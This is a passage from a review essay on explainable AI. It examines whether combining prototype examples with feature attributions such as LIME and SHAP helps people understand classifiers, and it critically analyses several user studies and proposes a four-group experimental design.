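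The surrogate gave the same answer as the language model on 89.6% of texts on average. The tests used four kinds of text and four fairly small models, all much weaker than the best models of 2026. In the results for three of the models, agreement ranged from 70.2% to 98.6%. When the surrogate and the language model disagree, ProtoSurE explains an answer that the language model did not give. The two may also reach the same answer in different ways.

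The attributions themselves contributed little, since leaving them out lowered agreement by only 0.6 to 0.8 points on average. Two of the paper's tables also give different figures for the same model and kind of text (83.2% and 86.2%), and this 3-point difference is larger than the average effect of the attributions.

Wei and colleagues therefore also tested whether the language model depends on the sentences that ProtoSurE ranks as important, by deleting sentences and checking whether the model's answer changed. Across three models, deleting the top sentence changed the answer in 16.5% of cases on average, compared with 13.2% for the best rival method. This comes closer than agreement to testing the model's reasons, because it involves the language model itself. The answer usually stayed the same, but that doesn't prove the ranking wrong, since a review with three positive sentences is still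 positive with two. With GPT-4o-mini and hotel reviews, deleting ProtoSurE's top sentence changed the answer in 19.7% of cases, compared with 18.8% for SHAP's. On comprehensiveness, another deletion measure, ProtoSurE scored only 0.005, barely above the 0.004 for a method that asks the model to explain itself.

### What the scores leave out

Programs can calculate all these scores without showing anyone an explanation. Fidelity and agreement compare the outputs of two programs, feature diversity counts highlighted features, and deletion tests record how altering the text changes a model's output. None of them depends on whether a person notices the highlighted features, knows what they mean or can use them to predict the next output. *This part looks alike this* claims in its abstract that the method "improves user comprehension", but the paper contains no test with users. *Alike Parts* corrects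 this by describing the claim as a hypothesis for future studies.

A person could understand an explanation perfectly and still be wrong about the model, because the attribution itself may be wrong. Karolczak and Stefanowski warn in their position paper that trivial changes in how a table encodes its features can drastically alter attributions. In the diabetes example, suppose the table contains the glucose value twice and the model uses the average of the two columns. Its outputs stay the same, but SHAP would split the credit, giving each column 3 points for the patient and 2.5 for the prototype. Squaring reduces each column's weight further, to 0.020. This is below the new average of 0.042, so the program highlights only body mass index, although the model relies on glucose as much as before.

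Attributions for images have a different weakness. LIME, for example, runs the classifier on copies of the image with patches greyed out. These copies look unlike anything the classifier saw in training, so its outputs for them may reveal little about how it handles ordinary photographs.

Such errors are hard to check for because researchers usually have no independent record of what a model used. Kenny and colleagues tried two substitutes for such a record. First, they hid the regions that various methods had marked as important and measured how much the predicted class's score fell. For ImageNet photographs, hiding regions marked by LIME and a similar method lowered the score less than hiding random regions. Kenny and colleagues think the hidden patches still showed the outline of the object. If so, the test may have made correct attributions look wrong.

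They then hid marked regions in the training images, trained the network further and measured its accuracy on new images. When they hid the regions marked by one of their own methods, accuracy on birds fell to 45.9%, compared with 61.6% when they hid random regions. On ImageNet, the difference was smaller (65.7% against 68.4%). The marked regions therefore contain information that a network can use to recognise the object. But the further training changed the network, so the test cannot show whether the original network used those regions for any particular photograph.

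## Adding feature attributions to examples: trials with people

The trials that come closest to testing whether people understand a model better when they see attributions and examples together date from 2020 to 2026. Researchers attached scores to other kinds of example, used scores to choose the examples, or added local explanations to global ones. None of the trials combined MMD-critic's prototypes and criticisms with LIME or SHAP scores.

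### What a direct test would need

The basic design splits participants into four groups, which see only examples, only feature attributions, both, or neither. Everyone then does the same task, such as predicting the model's output for new inputs (forward simulation).

An attribution always belongs to a particular input, so people who get only attributions must also see some cases. People who get neither attributions nor selected examples can't predict much about a model unless they have seen a few of its outputs. The simplest solution is for everyone to study the same number of cases, each with the model's output. Two groups study cases picked at random, and the other two study prototypes and criticisms. In each pair, one group also sees attributions. The random cases are a control for whether careful selection matters. The accuracies in this table are invented.

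| Cases studied | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random cases | 55% | 62% |
| Prototypes and criticisms | 60% | 75% |

Here, scores raise accuracy by 7 points with random cases and by 15 points with prototypes and criticisms. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

$$I=(p_{\text{both}}-p_{\text{examples}})-(p_{\text{scores}}-p_{\text{neither}})=(75-60)-(62-55)=8$$

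A positive interaction means that each kind of explanation makes the other more useful. If the group with both had scored 67%, the interaction would be zero. The combination would still give the best results, but only because two separate benefits add up. Someone deciding whether to add scores to a set of prototypes only needs to compare 60% with 75%. But showing that examples and attributions make up for each other's weaknesses requires a positive interaction.

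Interactions are hard to measure because the uncertainty in all four accuracies adds up. With 500 independent answers per group, the standard error of the interaction is about 4.3 points, so even these 8 points would be less than two standard errors.

The model should be wrong on about half of the test inputs, and the researchers should report those inputs separately. A fifth group could see prototypes and criticisms with the scores shuffled among the features. If it did as well as the group with the real scores, people would not be using the information in them. Reading time should also be equal, since people take longer over two explanations and the extra study may help by itself. (A strict limit could put the combination at a disadvantage, so a second version without one would be useful.)

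Finally, the explanation must not reveal the output that people have to predict. LIME's scores for an input often do, so people should not see the scores for the inputs they are tested on.

### Scores on ordinary cases

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) met several of these conditions. Its participants, 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, made 2,166 predictions of model outputs. The models, neural networks that predate today's language models, classified film reviews as positive or negative and predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Half of the test outputs were wrong, so a participant who always named the true class would predict the model's output correctly 50% of the time.

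In the forward test, participants studied 16 cases with the true labels and the model's outputs, then predicted the model's outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The LIME condition therefore compares ordinary cases with and without scores, which is the comparison in the top row of the table above.

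Participants also took a counterfactual test. They saw an input with the model's output and predicted the output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original input and then with one.

The prototypes came from a separate network, which had 40 per class for the reviews and 20 per class for the incomes. It gives each input the class of its closest prototype. Participants saw that prototype and up to six feature scores. For a word $t$ in a review $x$, the score is

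$$s_t=f(x)-f(x_{-t}),\qquad f(x)=\max_k\, e^{-\lVert g(x)-p_k\rVert^2}$$

where $g(x)$ contains the network's internal values for the review, $p_k$ is a prototype of the predicted class, and $x_{-t}$ is the review with the word blanked out. A high score means that the review resembles the prototype much less without that word. So although Hase and Bansal call this condition "Prototype", it already combines an example with feature scores.

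Their "Composite" condition combined this with LIME, Anchor and a small input change that would flip the output. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people received explanations, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval. Each answer counts once in the first two columns and once in the last two.

| Explanation | Reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
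|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Prototype with scores | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the changes for LIME on the income data and for prototypes in the counterfactual test were statistically significant. Hase and Bansal tested 20 changes, including those for two methods left out of this table, so they should expect about one significant result by chance.

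The Composite explanations included LIME's scores, yet people's accuracy at predicting the model's output on the income data rose by only 0.3 points with them, compared with 11.3 with LIME alone. The gap is about 1.6 standard errors, so it may be due to chance, but there is no sign that people did better with more explanations. People still gave the Composite explanations some of the highest ratings, but those who rated an explanation higher were not clearly more likely to predict the output correctly.

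Some of the prototypes' 9.5-point gain in the counterfactual test may come from practice. Participants always answered first without an explanation and then with one, and nobody answered twice without explanations. All five methods showed a gain in that test, about 6 points on average. In the forward test, the average change was close to zero. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them next to the input, and some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

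Two of the reviews show when feature scores can make a prototype useful. The model had classified one of them, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. The closest prototype was a lukewarm review of another film, and the scores attributed the similarity to the words "but" and "funny". The altered version kept both words, which suggested that the model would still classify it as positive, and it did. Five of six answers from people with prototypes or LIME were correct, up from three of six.

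The other review called a film "bittersweet". Its closest prototype praised a director's work, and no word scored high enough to be shown. Participants had no way to tell which similarity mattered, or whether it would remain after the changes to the review. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

### Scores on untypical cases

Part of the 2023 experiment by Jalali and colleagues comes closer to prototypes and criticisms. Its 46 participants had technical backgrounds, and each saw either LIME or SHAP scores throughout. To learn how a neural network sorted Boston homes into three price classes, they first studied one home from each class. These were meant to be homes the network had classified correctly and with high confidence. They then predicted the network's output for two homes it had misclassified.

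They next studied more homes with scores, this time close to the network's decision boundary, including some it had misclassified. Then they predicted the outputs for the same two test homes again.

| Scores | Correct after confident cases | Correct after adding boundary cases |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20 of 48 answers (42%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |
| SHAP | 15 of 44 answers (34%) | 23 of 44 (52%) |

With three classes, guessing would be right 33% of the time. So people who had studied only confident cases could barely predict the network's mistakes, but they improved considerably after seeing the others. By Stock and Cisse's confidence rule, the confident cases resemble prototypes and the others resemble criticisms, so this is the closest these trials come to testing both kinds of example with LIME or SHAP.

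But everyone saw scores, so the experiment can't show whether the scores contributed anything. One participant reported ignoring them and always comparing the test home's feature values with those of the labelled homes. The improvement also came on a second attempt at the same two questions. Testing whether the untypical cases were responsible would have required another group that studied the same number of additional typical cases.

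### Using scores to choose the examples

In an earlier experiment by Ford and Keane, non-experts missed more than half of a network's errors on handwritten Kannada numerals. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, they returned to these numerals and used feature attributions to choose better examples.

Their program runs LIME on 1,000 training images of each numeral to find the patches that matter most. It then applies SAGE, a relative of SHAP that measures importance across a whole dataset, and discards patches that make little difference overall. It also computes an average-looking image $P_c$ of the numeral by taking the median brightness of each pixel. Every candidate image $N$ gets a penalty for differing from $P_c$ inside the important patches:

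$$L(N)=\rho\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert M^i\odot(N-P_c)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $M^i$ equals 1 inside patch $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $\rho$ is a constant, set to 1 in the experiment. Participants saw the three images with the lowest penalties.

Ford and Keane call these images neighbours, but the input affects the formula only through the network's label for it, which determines the class $c$. If the program ranks every training image in the class, all inputs labelled "4" get the same three examples, which makes them prototypes. The paper also mentions retrieving candidates near the input first, in which case the examples could vary. Either way, the chosen images were more typical of the class than ordinary neighbours (an average distance of 4.14 from $P_c$, against 5.55) and less like the input (6.87, against 4.92). The trial therefore usefully compares typical examples with similar ones.

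Ford and Keane recruited 98 native English speakers, who judged whether a neural network had labelled each of 36 numerals correctly. Half of the labels were wrong.

| | Ordinary neighbours | Feature-guided neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean agreement with wrong labels (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Mean agreement with correct labels (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Right judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Wrong judgements | 21% | 17% |
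| Seconds per numeral | 15.7 | 12.9 |

The remaining judgements were apparently undecided. People who saw the more typical examples were more likely to doubt wrong labels, but no more likely to doubt correct ones. They were also faster. If the groups were the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point gain in right judgements is about 0 to 10 points.

This is probably because the nearest neighbours of a misread numeral share its peculiarities, which makes the wrong label look plausible. A typical example makes the mismatch easier to see. The result is encouraging for using prototypes to check predictions, but without a group that saw no examples, we can't tell how much either kind of example helped.

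The trial provides much less evidence about attributions. Participants never saw scores, and a version of COLE also used attributions to choose the "ordinary" neighbours. A third group could have seen the images closest to $P_c$ over the whole picture, without the LIME and SAGE patches. If that group had done just as well, typicality alone would explain the improvement.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the examples, or in trust or satisfaction.

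### Adjusting examples for their differences

*Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from property valuation. To price a house, a valuer looks up what similar houses sold for and adjusts those prices for each difference. In an example from the paper's program, a similar house had sold for $600,000. The house being priced is smaller (910 square feet instead of 1,180), which lowers the estimate by $76,800. Its better condition adds $2,800 and its slightly more central location adds $44,800, giving about $570,700. The adjustments act as feature attributions for the differences between two cases.

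In the main trial, 330 people estimated house prices or software developers' salaries. They saw between one and four similar cases, with the actual price or salary and the model's prediction for each. One group saw only these cases. A second also saw a linear formula fitted to the similar cases, and a third saw adjustments based on LIME. The fourth group saw "trace" adjustments, which move from the similar case to the new one in small steps.

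The steps matter because LIME fits a straight line around the similar case. A model might add $100 per square foot for small houses but $50 for large ones. LIME would apply a single rate to the whole difference in size, while the trace can change the rate from one step to the next.

People with LIME's adjustments did no better than people with only the similar cases. Those with trace adjustments made smaller errors than the other groups (p < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges for the true value (p = 0.0008). Zhang and colleagues show the group averages only in charts, so it is hard to say how large the benefit was. Errors fell when people saw two similar cases instead of one, but rose when they saw four instead of three.

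This is the clearest evidence in these trials that adding attribution-like information to examples can help people. It is weaker evidence that people understood the model, because they estimated the true price or salary, not the model's output. The program also combined the adjusted values into an estimate that they could copy. In computer tests on house prices, the estimates based on trace adjustments were the most accurate, so people who copied them would have improved without understanding the model.

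Earlier interviews with 25 students suggest that some people use the program this way. One student who saw LIME's adjustments checked whether they went in a sensible direction, then followed the suggested price. Another trusted the trace adjustments after a few practice cases and felt too lazy to keep opening the detailed steps. A fair control group would see the same estimate without the adjustments.

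The house example also shows how hard it can be to judge an explanation. One adjustment adds $44,800 for a location only 0.05 miles (about 80 metres) closer to downtown. This might be a flaw in the model or in the adjustment, and a user can't tell which. Together, the adjustments lower the price by $29,300, but the model's predictions for the two houses differ by $49,800, so in this case at least, the adjustments don't closely reproduce the model's behaviour.

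### Adding local explanations to global ones

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, tested whether people could predict a model's output better with both global and local explanations. They used concepts, such as "striped" or "horse shape", and not prototypes. To define a concept, they collected pictures that illustrate it and found the direction in the network's internal values that separates them from other pictures. In one version of their method, the local score of a concept is

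$$h(a)-h(a-\lambda v)$$

where $a$ contains the internal values for a picture, $v$ is the concept's direction, $\lambda$ determines how much of the concept to remove, and $h$ is the network's output for the class. The score is therefore a kind of attribution, with concepts in place of input features. The global explanation showed scores for the class as a whole.

The 78 participants were machine learning researchers and practitioners. They predicted whether Inception, an image classifier from the 2010s, would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". The table gives their accuracy.

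| Pictures | No explanation | Global only | Global and local |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 69% | 65% | 82% |
| Classifier right (19) | 66% | 66% | 84% |
| Classifier wrong (11) | 68% | 68% | 74% |
| People disagreed on the true label (10) | 65% | 58% | 72% |

The numbers are slightly inconsistent, since the 69% in the first row is higher than all three figures below it. Averaging the lower rows, weighted by the number of pictures, gives 66% without explanations and 78% with both, so the gap is still about 12 points.

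The cause of the gap is less clear. No group saw only local explanations, so the global ones may have contributed nothing. Participants also saw the local scores for the same picture whose label they had to predict. A high score means that a concept raised the output for "zebra", so high scores suggest that the classifier chose "zebra", and scores near zero suggest that it didn't. In the paper's example, a cross between a donkey and a zebra, all the scores were zero and the classifier did not choose "zebra". People could therefore do well by inferring the answer from the scores, without learning anything they could apply to another picture.

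When the classifier was wrong, the 6-point gain was not statistically significant, but this result is uncertain because there were only 11 such pictures. Schrouff and colleagues also report that participants wondered whether scores near zero meant a negative prediction, and whether the list of concepts covered everything that mattered.

Some participants said they had combined the two kinds of explanation, giving a local score more weight if the global explanation showed that the concept was important for the class. We might hope people would combine prototypes with attributions in the same way, but prototypes don't come with numbers for how important each feature is.

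### Attributions also need explaining

Adding scores to a prototype helps only if people understand the scores. Jalali and colleagues tested this in another part of their experiment. Participants studied three low-priced homes with LIME or SHAP scores and then answered questions about two more. For instance, they were asked which two features had the most influence on the class and how a certain value affected the probability of that class. They gained two points for a right answer and lost one for a wrong one.

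The network's prediction was confident for the first home, but the second home was closer to the decision boundary. With SHAP, the average score fell from 8.18 for the first home to 5.55 for the second. With LIME, the scores were 5.42 and 6.00, which is not a significant difference. SHAP therefore had an advantage over LIME only for the confident prediction. Since there was only one home of each kind, something else about the second home could have caused the drop in SHAP's score.

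If the boundary is responsible, combined explanations may work poorly for the cases where people most need help, which are those near the boundary. Methods that choose criticisms by how easily an output changes will pick such cases, whereas MMD-critic's criticisms can lie anywhere. People may also not notice the problem. Of 20 participants who compared the two homes, 15 said the first had been harder, but none of those 15 answered the questions about the second one correctly.

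Participants' comments show how they misread the displays. SHAP's charts changed scale from one home to the next, so some people mistook a tiny contribution for a large one because its bar was long. LIME's ranges of values seemed to contradict each other. For example, it might attribute one low price to a feature value between 0.26 and 0.36, and another to a value below 0.26. LIME also showed when a feature made the predicted class less likely, but not which other class became more likely.

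Fixed scales and clearer labels would help with some of these misunderstandings, but people can also read an explanation correctly and then conclude too much from it. Xuan, Small and colleagues studied this problem in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2025), with 200 people and two simple models, a logistic regression and a decision tree. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it showed and another about something it left open.

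In one study, people understood feature importance and pictures of the decision boundary better than counterfactuals and descriptions of the model's structure. But they also drew more unfounded conclusions from the two kinds of explanation they understood better, and those who did so were overconfident. The models were simple enough to explain accurately, so these mistakes show that even accurate explanations can mislead people. The study did not test LIME or SHAP.

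One proposed remedy is to choose a second explanation that corrects likely misreadings of the first. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, define the information that explanation $Y$ adds to explanation $X$ as

$$IG(Y,X)=H(Y)-I(X;Y)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the amount of intelligible information in $Y$ and $I(X;Y)$ is the amount the two share. They want the second explanation to add a lot, but with enough overlap that people can connect it to the first. The formula is more of a guide than a measurement, since they suggest only rough substitutes for $H$, such as the number of features. They have not yet tested the idea on users.

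They also say that prototypes and criticisms do not show broader patterns or how the model generalises, and that feature attributions do not show how features interact or how important they are overall. Combining the two would therefore still leave much of the model's general behaviour unexplained.

Adding feature attributions to examples might even encourage a new mistake. Suppose a program shows a typical diabetes patient and highlights glucose as the main reason for the prediction. The highlighting applies only to that patient, but because the patient is typical, people may conclude that glucose is the main reason in most cases. The four-group trial could test for this by asking participants to mark a few statements about the model as true, false or impossible to tell from the explanation. If people given both kinds of explanation marked more of the impossible-to-tell statements as true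 or false, this would count against the combination even if they predicted the model's output better.
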